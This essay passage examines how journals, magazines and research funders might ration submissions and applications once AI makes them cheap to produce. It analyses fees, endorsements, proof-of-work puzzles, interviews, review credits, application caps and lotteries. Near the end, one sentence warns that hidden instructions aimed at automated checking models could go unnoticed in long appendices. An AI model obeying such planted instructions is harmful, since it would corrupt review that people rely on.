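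Some people fake or steal a reputation instead of buying one. Authors recommend referees who don't exist or list co-authors who never took part, and some people use false identities to become guest editors, according to a session description from the Society for Scholarly Publishing (SSP). Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that people with no connection to a large scientific collaboration have put its name on their papers without telling it.

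Endorsements are an obvious thing to sell. ArXiv tells endorsers to vouch only for people submitting their own work, but it doesn't make endorsers' identities public, so only its staff can see if one person has endorsed 200 strangers. Nobody seems to have published a count of sold endorsements, and it would be wrong to assume that the trade is large. But a newcomer who needs an endorsement and knows nobody who can give one may be willing to buy it, even from a fraud who takes the money and has no right to endorse. A reputation system can therefore bring back the fee scams that a gatekeeper avoided by not charging.

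A fraudster can steal submission fees with only a website and some authors who believe it. Abusing a reputation system takes longer, because the fraudster must first earn, buy or steal a good name. But each trusted insider can then do far more damage, like the few editors at PLOS ONE who handled many of its retracted papers.

Fee fraud mostly takes money from authors, who may notice. When referees or editors approve each other's papers, everyone involved is satisfied, and the readers who lose out don't know it happened. But such a ring is much easier to trace than money sent to a call centre abroad, because it leaves a trail in the journal's own records. Richardson and colleagues found some of the PLOS ONE editors by looking at who handled whose papers, and arXiv could search its endorsements in the same way.

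### Ways in for newcomers

Probation temporarily admits newcomers on stricter terms. *Open Letter* proposes a provisional route at arXiv that would let staff review a paper by someone without an endorser. A journal could limit a new name to one submission until it had decided on that paper, which would block almost all of a mass sender's papers while barely affecting an honest beginner. The limit fails if the sender can open 100 accounts, so probation needs at least a rough check that each person submits under only one name.

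Friedman and Resnick's result also suggests that probation does less harm when established members get some benefit from it. Making newcomers wait six months benefits nobody, but asking them to deposit their data and code, or to supply a file that links every reference to its source, saves a referee some work.

Reserved places protect newcomers from competition with established authors, but not from fake newcomers. If a journal reserves 200 readings a year for first-time authors, assigns them by lottery, and receives 400 honest applications, each applicant has a one in two chance of being read. Another 1,600 submissions under invented names would cut that chance to one in ten. ACL Rolling Review's lottery for papers without a qualified reviewer has this weakness.

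A learned society, library or funder could sponsor newcomers who lack contacts by appointing a few people to read first papers by strangers and endorse the reasonable ones. Newcomers would then not have to write to professors at random. If each check took 15 minutes, one person working 20 hours a week could handle 80 newcomers a week. The sponsor should pay these readers a salary, not a fee for each endorsement, and should not charge applicants. Otherwise it would repeat the problem of the literary agents who lived on reading fees.

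## Can submitters prove effort that a machine cannot fake?

Newcomers who can't afford a fee and know nobody to vouch for them can still offer their time. A gatekeeper could ask them for proof of effort, meaning evidence that the sender put time, work or computation into the submission. Polished writing used to be such proof, but gatekeepers now need something that a model can't produce for a few cents.

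### Postage paid in computing time

Email users faced a similar problem with junk mail decades ago. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before each message went through. The puzzle must take much longer to solve than to check, and solving a thousand of them must take about a thousand times as much computation as solving one.

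One of their puzzles uses remainders. The sender's computer turns the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number $x$, then has to find a number $y$ whose square leaves the remainder $x$ when divided by a large prime. With the prime 23 and $x = 13$, one answer is 6, because its square is 36, which is 23 plus 13. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes about 1,000 with a prime of the length they suggest. Recipients could exempt their friends from the puzzle.

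Adam Back independently came up with a similar scheme in 1997 and described it in *Hashcash* (2002). The sender's computer tries random strings until a scrambling function turns one into a number that begins with enough zeros. Each extra binary zero doubles the average number of tries, so 20 zeros take about a million tries. Back acknowledged that people with fast processors have an advantage.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. A spammer's computer, power and internet connection cost about $1 a day. At the 0.1 cents a message that advertisers had once paid, sending 2,000 messages a day would cover that and a modest wage. To keep a spammer below that number, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds. The average honest computer sent about 60 messages a day, 33 times fewer, but spammers could buy machines four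 times as fast, which would cut the margin to about a factor of eight.

Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, holding spam to 1% of genuine mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, only four times the honest average. Honest people vary in how much they send, and Laurie and Clayton found, from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, that hourly limits this tight would obstruct 5% to 13% of legitimate users.

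Requiring computation is more practical for magazines and journals than for email, because honest authors submit far less often than they send email. A magazine could require a day of computing for each submission. At 2004 prices, that would cost a spammer about 75 cents for the machine and power, more than the 60 cents that the poor writer in the first section expects to earn from a story. An honest writer who already owned a computer would pay about 25 cents for electricity and wouldn't need a bank card. But a writer with only an old phone could wait weeks for the computation to finish, and a sender using hijacked machines would pay nothing.

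### When a nuisance sorts people

Economists use the word "ordeal" for a burden that people must bear to qualify for something and that benefits nobody. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) explains why a welfare programme might include one. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another would gain 10. If tedious paperwork would take away 11 units from each of them, only the first applies.

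An ordeal can therefore sort people even if it burdens everyone equally, as long as their gains differ enough. It works better if it is less burdensome for the people who gain most. For example, an insurer that pays only for hospital treatment puts off people with minor complaints, while most very sick patients want to be in hospital anyway. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that such restrictions have to be substantially more burdensome for impostors than for the intended recipients.

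Gatekeepers can already charge a fee to sort authors by how much they expect to gain, and the money can at least be put to use. Proof of effort wastes work, so it is justified only if it burdens careless senders more than serious ones.

AI agents can reverse that difference. Suppose a journal requires a form that takes five hours to fill in, authors value their time at $40 an hour, and publication is worth $3,000 to them. The form costs an author $200 in time, so it is worth completing if the chance of acceptance is at least 6.7%. Now suppose an agent can complete it for $2, which the journal forbids but can't detect. An author who breaks the rule needs only a 0.07% chance. A careless sender with a 0.1% chance will use the agent and submit, while an honest author with a 5% chance, who would fill in the form by hand, will not submit.

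Doubling the length of the form raises the two thresholds to 13.3% and 0.13%, which mostly drives away more of the honest authors. If the journal allows agents instead, the form costs each submitter $2 and screens out almost no one, and the journal has many forms to read.

### Wasted effort and useful effort

Dwork and Naor regretted that solving their puzzles served only to deter, and hoped somebody would find a version with another use. Similarly, if 1,000 authors each spend five hours on a form, they use 5,000 hours and save the journal none. Each could instead write a careful review in that time, which would give the journal 1,000 referee reports.

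Useful effort also has drawbacks. The gatekeeper has to check that it is real, whereas a computer can check a puzzle instantly. A sham journal could also copy unpublished data or sell someone's code, though it would have no use for solved puzzles.

| Proof | What it costs a serious author | How a careless sender gets round it | Use to the gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzle | Electricity | Hijacked computers | None |
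| Cover letter | An evening | A model writes it | Little |
| Log of the writing process | Privacy, and some setting up | A program that imitates typing | Little |
| Code and data that run | Tidying up existing files | Invented data | Software can rerun the analysis |
| Live interview | An hour, with little preparation | A stand-in, or answers from a model | Shows whether authors know their work |
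| Substantial revision | Days or months | A model rewrites the text and invents results | A better paper, if it is honest |
| Reviewing before submitting | Several hours | A machine-written review | A referee report, if it is real |

### Letters, logs and files

Cover letters have been studied the most, because employers relied on them. *Making Talk Cheap* studied tailored applications on a freelance site. Employers there get around 60 applications within minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites an estimate by Cui and colleagues that the link between the quality of a letter and the chance of a callback fell by half once applicants had an AI writing tool. Employers instead gave more weight to work histories, which newcomers don't have.

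*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that models improve weaker applicants' letters the most, but that this brought no extra interviews because the improvement was mostly in standard passages, which matter less to recruiters. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) estimates that employers and startup investors screened senders 4 to 9% less accurately when the senders could use ChatGPT. Accuracy improved for senders from non-English-speaking countries, presumably because awkward English had been hiding their ability. A journal that banned help with letters could therefore become worse at judging the authors it already finds hardest to judge.

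Making recommendation letters easier to write can even hurt the people who write them. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who recommends students to an employer. When an AI agent cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 units to 1, the employer takes such letters into account only one time in six. Fewer students get hired, and the professor is worse off too, because the professor cannot convincingly promise not to use the agent.

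A log of the writing process, which records keystrokes, pauses and deleted drafts, can't prove that a person typed the text. A program can generate the log or type the story into the recording software with plausible hesitations. If a log could prove human typing, it would be strong evidence, because copying out a 5,000-word machine-written story at 40 words a minute would take about two hours, far too long for an expected payment of 60 cents. Honest authors who write by hand or dictate would have trouble supplying a log, and others would object to being watched. There seem to be no published trials of such logs at magazines or journals.

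Working code and data are better proof of effort. Researchers who did the study already have the files and need only a few hours to tidy them for sharing, while somebody who made up the results has to invent data that produce them. An agent can also invent such data, and checking where data came from is harder than rerunning the code. The requirement also doesn't stop an agent that has run a real but trivial study, since its files will work.

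Asking for a substantial revision is a very poor test of effort. An honest biologist may need three months to add an experiment, while a careless submitter can have a model write up invented results the same day. Referees also have to read the paper both before the request and after the revision.

### Talking to the author

A serious author needs little preparation for an interview, but a careless one has to learn what the paper claims, and someone who submits 100 papers has to do that 100 times. Interviews seem to distinguish serious authors from careless ones well, judging by the authors at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. Other institutions are also going back to watching people work. Cetemen and Ozdenoren mention that the accountancy body ACCA has held its exams at test centres, where available, since March 2026.

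Interviews use up the editors' time they are supposed to save. A 15-minute interview for each of the 14,805 stories *Clarkesworld* received in 2025 would take about 3,700 hours. Interviews for only the 179 stories that reached the second round would take about 45 hours, but they would not reduce the first round of reading.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) offers a way to think about this shortage. It distinguishes "artifacts", such as application letters, from "hard signals", such as supervised work trials, which applicants have to produce without AI. If being taken for a strong applicant is worth $300, a trial that takes weak applicants $300 worth of effort deters them. If strong applicants find the trial a tenth as hard, it takes them only $30 worth of effort. If the employer only has time for a trial a third as long, it takes weak applicants $100 worth of effort,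 and strong applicants have to make up the other $200 of deterrence by producing more impressive letters.

In the model, a longer trial doesn't always help, because a company with a monopoly on AI assistance may respond by changing its product and prices to serve weak applicants, who then pass for strong ones. This is less of a concern where several companies sell similar tools. Vaccari finds that price competition between them lets employers learn which applicants are strong.

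A sender can cheat in an interview by reading answers off a screen, hiring a stand-in or using a synthetic face and voice. Interviews also end anonymous review if the interviewer is a referee, and they are harder for authors who are nervous, deaf or working in a second language. An editor could reduce these difficulties by letting authors choose between speaking and typing live, though typed answers are the easiest for a model to supply.

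### Paying in reviews

Fox and Petchey proposed in 2010 that researchers earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other people's. Quorum, the journal described in *Paying for Publication with Peer Review*, has worked this way since September 2026. Each paper needs three reviews, and nobody can buy or transfer the credits reviewers earn. Its founding editor, Murat Ozer, tested the rules with a simulation covering two years.

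To start the system, Ozer lets up to 20 invited scholars submit without a credit. When he left out this exemption, nobody submitted in any of the 40 runs. With the exemption, the simulated journal grew from 40 members to about 330, who submitted 603 papers and published 318. Members earned about 1,800 credits and spent only 583, so they soon had little reason to keep reviewing. Ozer suggests capping the number of unspent credits or making them expire.

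Finding reviewers was harder in a small field. In one with about 60 members, 49% of papers still lacked three reviewers after 60 days if the journal invited only specialists in the paper's own area. When it also invited people from related areas and called for volunteers after a week, the share fell to 5%.

These figures come from assumptions, since the journal had only just opened. The most important assumption is that every simulated reviewer reads the paper. Each recommendation equals the paper's true quality plus a random error, so the simulation can't show what happens when reviewers commit the obvious fraud of pasting in a machine-written report. A careful review takes five hours by Azar's estimate, while a model can write a report for a few cents. The sorting reverses as it did with the five-hour form, and this time it harms other authors.

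Quorum has no editor to handle each paper, and a paper is rejected if two of its three reviewers reject it. If 30% of reviewers let a model do the work, they would be in the majority on about 22% of papers. As safeguards, the journal requires at least 150 words and five scores in each review, lets editors cancel the credit for a poor one, and has authors rate how helpful each review was. A model can easily produce the words and scores, and authors may give high ratings to fluent praise.

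Quorum's limit of two open reviews per person may restrain careless members more than the effort of reviewing does. It restricts how quickly they can earn credits, so the scheme works partly as a submission cap.

### Asking for more ambitious work

Instead of a separate proof, an editor can demand more of the paper itself, although Achim's model, introduced in the first section, shows that this uses up reviewing time. The required scope has to be high enough that

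$$G \le c(x_H) - c(x_L)$$

Here $G$ is what a weak researcher would gain from getting the review meant for strong work. The terms on the right are the costs of producing a paper of scope $x_H$, which is expected from strong researchers, and one of scope $x_L$, which is expected from weak ones.

In Achim's illustration, production costs rise with the square of a paper's scope. Suppose a paper of scope $x$ costs $4x^2$ dollars, and a weak researcher who would otherwise submit nothing would gain $400 by imitating a strong one. The editor has to require a scope of 10 to deter imitation. If AI makes papers 100 times cheaper, the cost falls to $0.04x^2$ and the required scope rises to 100. If each unit of scope takes the same time to check, every strong paper takes ten times as long to review.

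An editor without that much reviewing time has to make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Each hour of reviewing then yields less verified knowledge. Achim assumes that referees volunteer less when an hour of their time achieves less, which makes the loss bigger. In one version of the model, if 10% more reviewing time would yield 5% more verified knowledge, an initial loss of 3% grows to 4%. Achim calls this the verification bottleneck. In the model, making papers easier to produce can reduce the amount of verified knowledge only because editors can't see quality directly.

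Achim also suggests a fee that rises with scope. A model can reduce the work of writing a long paper, but not the surcharge for submitting one. Suppose a journal publishes short notes, which get a light review, and full articles, which get a thorough one. After production costs but before fees, a weak researcher would gain $400 by submitting an article instead of a note, and a strong one would gain $900. If the journal charges $100 for a note and $600 for an article, the weak researcher chooses the note and the strong one chooses the article. Any difference between the two fees from $400 to $900 would separate them, provided both still find it worth submitting. A flat $100 fee would deter some people from submitting at all, but it would not affect the choice between a note and an article.

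This serves the same purpose as requiring submissions to be ambitious in scope, without adding to reviewers' work. But it still favours authors with grants, and it gives the journal a reason to persuade authors that their notes should be articles.

### Can strong authors still stand out?

Cetemen and Ozdenoren's result looks like the opposite of Achim's. In their model, workers show their ability through the output they submit, and they can buy machine output to pass off as their own. There is always an equilibrium in which employers still learn everyone's ability. Among workers who buy machine output, pay in that equilibrium is

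$$w = pS + \rho$$

where $S$ is the amount submitted, $p$ is the price of a unit of machine output and $\rho$ is a constant. Someone who buys one more unit pays $p$ and earns $p$ more, so there is no profit in posing as a better worker.

But the cheaper each unit is, the more of them a worker has to submit. To earn $1,000 more, a worker has to submit 100 extra units if each costs $10, and 10,000 if each costs ten cents. Employers in the model see all this output without effort, whereas Achim's editor has to find people to check it. The two results are therefore compatible, because strong authors can keep distinguishing themselves by submitting more even when referees can no longer read it all.

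Even when reading is free, no worker in this equilibrium gains from access to machine output, and nearly all lose, if the work has no value of its own, as with exam essays. The most able work harder than before to stay ahead, unless AI is very cheap. The result is somewhat fragile, because workers who buy machine output are indifferent between submitting more and less. Other equilibria exist in which the weakest workers submit the same amount and employers can't tell them apart.

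### A short brief and a long appendix

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes no longer treating the paper as proof of effort and dividing the review between people and models. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would read only the brief and decide whether the question is worth pursuing, the approach is convincing and the likely gains justify the effort. Models would rerun the code, recompute the statistics and give the reviewers a checklist of the results.

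This addresses Achim's problem because the appendix can grow without taking up more human time. If judging a brief takes half an hour and a full review takes five hours, the same reviewers can handle ten times as many submissions. Machine learning conferences have long combined short papers with unlimited appendices and are still overwhelmed. Kostakos replies that the conferences shortened the text without changing what they ask of reviewers.

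Critics could object that reviewers would reward an attractive pitch. Kostakos answers that the claims would also have to pass the automated checks, and that reviewers already let taste influence their judgements of soundness. The first answer works mainly for computational studies, which software can rerun. Kostakos also leaves open how reviewers would agree on what is worthwhile and who would audit the checking models. The plan is offered as a provocation, and Kostakos cites no evidence for it.

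Nothing in the plan discourages anyone from submitting. A model can write 1,500 persuasive words even more easily than a full paper, so submissions could grow tenfold and use up all the time saved. A journal that adopted the format would still need a cap or a fee. It would also have to guard against hidden instructions to the checking models, which would be more likely to go unnoticed in the appendix because no human reviewer would read it.

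## How can funders ration applications without charging for them?

Research funders face the same flood as journals, but they ask for long applications and mostly charge applicants nothing. A fee would be a poor screen. A Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), for early-career researchers, is worth €1.5 million over five years. Even if applicants valued it at only a tenth of that, since most of the money pays for staff and equipment, a €100 fee would deter only those with less than a one in 1,500 chance of winning. A fee large enough to deter more people would favour applicants whose universities could pay it.

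Funders have instead relied on the work of writing a proposal to limit applications. Applicants have to set out years of planned work and justify a budget, and most of that effort is wasted. If an ERC proposal takes 200 hours (an invented figure), applicants together spend about 2,300 hours per grant when one in 11 succeeds and 4,100 when one in 21 does. Language models reduce this waste, but they also remove the barrier to applying. Geraint Rees of University College London warned in *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (Times Higher Education) that with AI agents the marginal cost of an application "falls to zero".

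### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Rees and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, compared figures from 12 funders around the world. Applications in 2025 were on average 57% above their 2022 level, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The table gives three examples, the first from UKRI (2025), Britain's main public research funder. The latest total for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, EU grants for researchers with a doctorate, comes from Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions' *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026). The ERC's figures come from Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60% as Projected Success Rate Falls* (2026).

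| Funder or scheme | Rounds compared | Applications | Growth | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | 2017–18 and 2024–25 | 15,436 to 30,550 | 98% | 36% to 19% |
| Marie Curie fellowships | 2024 and 2026 | 10,360 to 21,627 | 109% | 16.4% to about 7% (expected) |
| ERC Starting Grants | 2026 and 2027 | 4,807 to 7,710 | 60% | 8.8% to 4.8% (expected) |

AI is only one cause of the growth in applications. The period covered by UKRI's figures starts five years before ChatGPT's release. Most of the growth in Marie Curie applications came in 2025, when they rose by 65%. According to Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%*, the likely reason was that the EU had been recruiting researchers abroad after American funding cuts and a crackdown on immigration.

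The ERC used to accept Starting Grant applications from researchers two to seven years after their doctorate, but its 2027 call admitted anyone up to ten years after it. Applications had grown by 22% the year before. Another 22% rise would have brought the total to about 5,900, so the wider window and anything else that was new would account for the remaining 1,800 or so. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) also mentions national budget cuts and applicants from the United States. The ERC cut the number of grants from 421 to 373, but this lowered the success rate less than the extra applications did. With 421 grants, the rate would still have fallen to 5.5%.

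The ERC's Advanced Grants, for senior researchers, are a useful comparison because they have no such window. Applications rose by 37% over two years, but by only 3.9% in the second year (ERC 2026). If AI were the main cause, its growing use should have produced a steadier rise. The ERC can't tell how much of the new text a machine wrote. *On the pressures facing the evaluation of ERC grant proposals* (AERG 2026), from an association of ERC grantees, asks the ERC to publish whatever it learns about the causes.

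There is better evidence that AI has changed the proposals themselves. Bulla and Mikula's *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* found that only about 5% of Marie Curie proposals now score below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%. High scores are so common that some proposals with 97 points out of 100 got no funding in the 2025 round, according to Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*. Applicants may have improved, or they may all have learned to write what assessors reward.

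### The American limit

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced two rules that took effect on 25 September. The first limits each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project) to six applications a year, including renewals, resubmissions and revisions. Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* lists exemptions for training and conference grants. Under the second rule, quoted in University of Rhode Island's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, NIH will not regard a proposal as the applicant's own ideas if the proposal or any section of it is "substantially developed by AI".

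NIH's reasons, given in the Federal Register (2025), were that some investigators had been submitting large numbers of applications, which could unfairly strain its reviewers. According to the copy of the notice at FR Tracker, AI tools had enabled people to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. NIH described the share of investigators who averaged more than six applications a year as "relatively low".

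A limit that affects so few people can't reduce the number of applications by much. Suppose 990 of 1,000 investigators send two applications a year and the other ten send ten each. A limit of six cuts the total from 2,080 to 2,040, or by 2%. It does protect reviewers from anyone who would send 40. Nobody seems to have published figures on the limit's effects, and comparing the years before and after it would also pick up the effects of the recent upheaval in American research funding.

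The AI rule is harder to enforce. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires the university's investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop their proposals. NIH can punish a false certification, but only if it can prove that AI substantially developed the proposal. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans "impossible to enforce".

Obeying the rule may also put applicants at a disadvantage. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large American universities. Proposals written with heavy use of AI were about four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding than those written with light use, even among proposals by the same investigator. The paper found no significant link at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. AI may not account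 for the whole difference at NIH, because investigators may have used it more on the proposals they cared about most.

### Deadlines and bans

The NSF cut applications to four earth science programmes by more than half by dropping their deadlines, without restricting who could apply. Eric Hand reported in *Science* in 2016 that the programmes received 804 proposals in 2014, before the change, and 327 in the first 11 months after they began accepting proposals at any time. At an annual rate, that is a fall of about 56%. The NSF's biology directorate dropped the deadlines for its main programmes in 2018.

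A deadline encourages people to send whatever they have, because missing it means a long wait. Without one, they can keep working on a weak proposal or give it up. Some of the missing proposals may only have been late, and there was no comparison group, but the fall is too large to dismiss. It might be smaller now, because many of those researchers presumably never got round to finishing, and an AI agent can finish a proposal for them at any time.

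Under a 2009 policy, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council limited repeatedly unsuccessful applicants to one application in the next 12 months. The limit applied to people with an overall success rate below 25% who had, within two years, submitted at least three proposals that ranked in the bottom half or failed before reaching a panel. The council had planned to exclude them entirely but relented after protests. Applications fell and success rates rose in the years that followed, but the limit was only partly responsible, because the council had also stopped accepting most resubmissions and universities had begun to check proposals more carefully.

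The ERC has long barred applicants with low scores from its next round or two, and in 2026 it tried to extend each ban by a year. Leptin (2026) wrote in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* that some of the ERC's 91 panels now had more than 250 proposals to assess, compared with 50 to 150 in the past, and that asking people to apply only when they were ready had not worked well.

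Suppose 1,000 researchers want to apply every year and 60% of applicants get a score that bars them from reapplying for a time. With a one-year ban, the number of applications settles at 625 a year, because $625 = 1{,}000 - 0.6 \times 625$. With a two-year ban, it settles at about 455. Such a ban reduces applications even if it deters nobody, because barred researchers can't apply. They can't return under a new name either, because a grant needs a real researcher and a host institution. But the ban relies on the first panel's judgement, so a good researcher whom an overworked panel misjudges has to wait as long as a hopeless one.

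More than 1,000 scientists objected, according to Science|Business. Within two weeks the ERC withdrew the longer bans for its main grants (ERC, 2026) and kept wider restrictions only for grants to small groups. The 60% increase in applications came in its next Starting Grant call.

### Short outlines and selection by universities

The scientists who objected to the bans asked the ERC to consider applications in two stages. A funder first asks for an outline of a few pages, then invites the best applicants to write a full proposal. Suppose a full proposal takes ten hours to review and an outline takes one. Reviewing 1,000 full proposals would take 10,000 hours. Reviewing 1,000 outlines and then 200 full proposals would take 3,000 hours, and 800 applicants would not have to write a full proposal.

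Outlines take less time to judge than full applications, but they tend to attract more applications because they are easier to write. In the example, the funder would still save time if 3,000 people sent outlines, since it would need 5,000 hours, but it would save no time if 8,000 did. Two of the NSF's biology divisions introduced short preliminary proposals in 2012 and gave them up when they dropped deadlines in 2018.

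A funder can reduce the number of applications more reliably by limiting how many each university may send. UKRI plans to use this approach more, and its *Improving the funding service* describes working with research organisations to manage demand for selected schemes that it expects to attract many applications. If 100 universities may each send three applications, the funder gets at most 300, however many drafts their staff produce. Fraudsters also find it much harder to invent a university than an author.

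A limit on applications per university moves the work of reading them to the universities. They know their own staff and can question them in person, so they may choose better than a distant reviewer with a stack of polished proposals. But a department head may favour a friend or a researcher with a safe record. The limit also gives weak and strong universities equal room, though the fourth-best idea at one may be better than the best at another. A limit per author has much the same weakness, but a limit per university also shuts out independent researchers completely.

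### Lotteries

Funders have turned to lotteries partly because reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably. In 2018, researchers had 43 reviewers score the same 25 NIH applications, and the reviewers hardly agreed. Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article on why more funders are drawing lots, describes that study and three schemes.

The Swiss National Science Foundation calculates a range of plausible ranks for each application. Since 2022, the panel has been able to draw lots when that range straddles the line between funded and unfunded. The British Academy draws lots among all applications that pass a quality threshold. A German foundation that supports university teaching used a draw to decide who could submit a full application.

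These schemes save very different amounts of work. Swiss reviewers still have to score every application and avoid only the final, least reliable distinctions between them. The German foundation's draw cut the cost of reviewing by an estimated 68%, and applicants who lost the draw didn't have to write a full application. Women's share of the awards also rose, from 38% to about 47%.

None of this makes people less likely to apply. Applications to the British Academy rose by about 70%. People who had expected reviewers to overlook them may have decided to try, and the share of Asian applicants rose from 13% to 19%. But applications to the 12 funders that Rees and Wilsdon studied grew by an average of 57% over roughly the same years, mostly without lotteries, so the British Academy's lottery may have contributed little to its increase.

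A lottery can reward flooding if one person may enter many times. Suppose a funder has 100 grants and 1,000 serious applicants who send one proposal each, and one other person sends 100 machine-written proposals. The table shows how many grants that person can expect under different rules.

| Rule | Serious proposals in the draw | Machine-written proposals in the draw | Grants the flooder expects |
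|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone enters | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Threshold that 40% of serious and 2% of machine-written proposals pass | 400 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Threshold that 95% of both pass | 950 | 95 | 9.1 |
| Everyone enters, one proposal each | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

A strict threshold cuts the flooder's expected winnings by about 95%, but flooding can still be profitable. If each grant were worth $10,000, the half a grant the flooder could expect to win would be worth $5,000, ten times the $500 it would cost to submit 100 proposals at $5 each. The threshold also gives a proposal that barely passes the same chance of funding as the best one, which is a better chance than it would have under a strict ranking.

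The third row should worry funders, because about 95% of Marie Curie proposals now score above the threshold, so a draw among them would be close to a draw among all applicants. A limit of one proposal per person protects the funder better than a weak threshold, and works well where applicants' identities are easy to check. The German foundation also required the people it drew to pass a review, so someone who flooded its draw would have taken places from serious applicants but probably not received much money.

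Huxiu also reports the objection that a lottery ignores experts' ability to judge how well a project fits the methods and open questions of its field. This objection is strong against a lottery among all proposals, but weak if the lottery includes only proposals that the experts couldn't choose between. Politicians may still find it hard to defend allocating public money by chance.

### Reviews by applicants and by machines

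Funders can also make applicants review each other's proposals. The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari suggested this in 2009 for allocating telescope time. When an NSF engineering programme tried it in 2013, each applicant had to assess seven other proposals. The ALMA observatory in Chile asks applicants to rank ten proposals for each one they submit. UKRI has also tried the method, and Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* describes the trial as a success.

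The supply of reviews grows with the number of applications, which is the method's main attraction. Someone who submitted 40 proposals under the NSF's rule would have to provide 280 reviews, which might deter them if they had to write the reviews themselves. It will hardly deter applicants who are willing to let a model write them. So the method mainly solves the shortage of reviewers, and reduces applications only if the funder can detect careless reviews.

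Applicants also have a reason to mark down their rivals. A funder can put rivals in separate groups so that nobody reviews a direct competitor. The NSF programme also gave a small bonus to applicants whose rankings agreed with other reviewers'. This discourages sabotage, but it may also discourage honest reviewers from supporting unusual ideas.

To save its reviewers' time, a British cybersecurity research network called CRANE used AI to reject half of the applications to a UKRI-funded call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had agreed to look at every application again after a backlash. CRANE therefore lost the time it had saved. Applicants who spend weeks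 on a proposal seem to expect a person to read it, even when most will be rejected.

Rees and Wilsdon would rather have funders judge the researchers than the proposals. Software would compile each applicant's publications, collaborations and career history, and help draw up the shortlist. It is harder to fake a career with a language model than to write a proposal with one. But young researchers have shorter records, and a funder that rewarded long publication lists would encourage researchers to send journals more machine-generated papers.

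### Grant scams

In a common fraud, scammers tell victims that they have won a grant, or are sure to get one, but must first pay a processing fee or tax. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that sued OMICS, tells Americans that the government never charges people to get a grant. This rule protects applicants as Yog's Law protects writers, even when the letter or website looks official.

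The rule that funders don't charge applicants has exceptions, such as some private grants for artists. It works for research because almost no public funder charges applicants. A funder that introduced a €20 fee to discourage machine-written proposals would weaken the rule for everyone, just as magazines with reading fees weaken Yog's Law.

Making applications free doesn't protect researchers from consultants, although charging for advice and editing can be honest. Some calls in the EU's research programme have success rates as low as 2%, according to Science|Business' *Surge in proposals coincides with rising use of generative AI tools*. At that rate, a consultant who takes 5% of each €500,000 grant won can expect an average of €500 per application. That wouldn't pay for weeks of careful work, but it is a good return on a proposal that a model wrote for a few euros. A consultant who charges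 €1,000 in advance earns more, and has no reason to turn away clients who have no chance. Limiting the number of applications per applicant doesn't stop this business, because each client is a different applicant.

The American Grant Professionals Association forbids its members to work for a percentage of the grant, but members who charge per application can still earn more by writing more of them. Many universities employ salaried staff to help with proposals, and those staff earn nothing extra from one more application.
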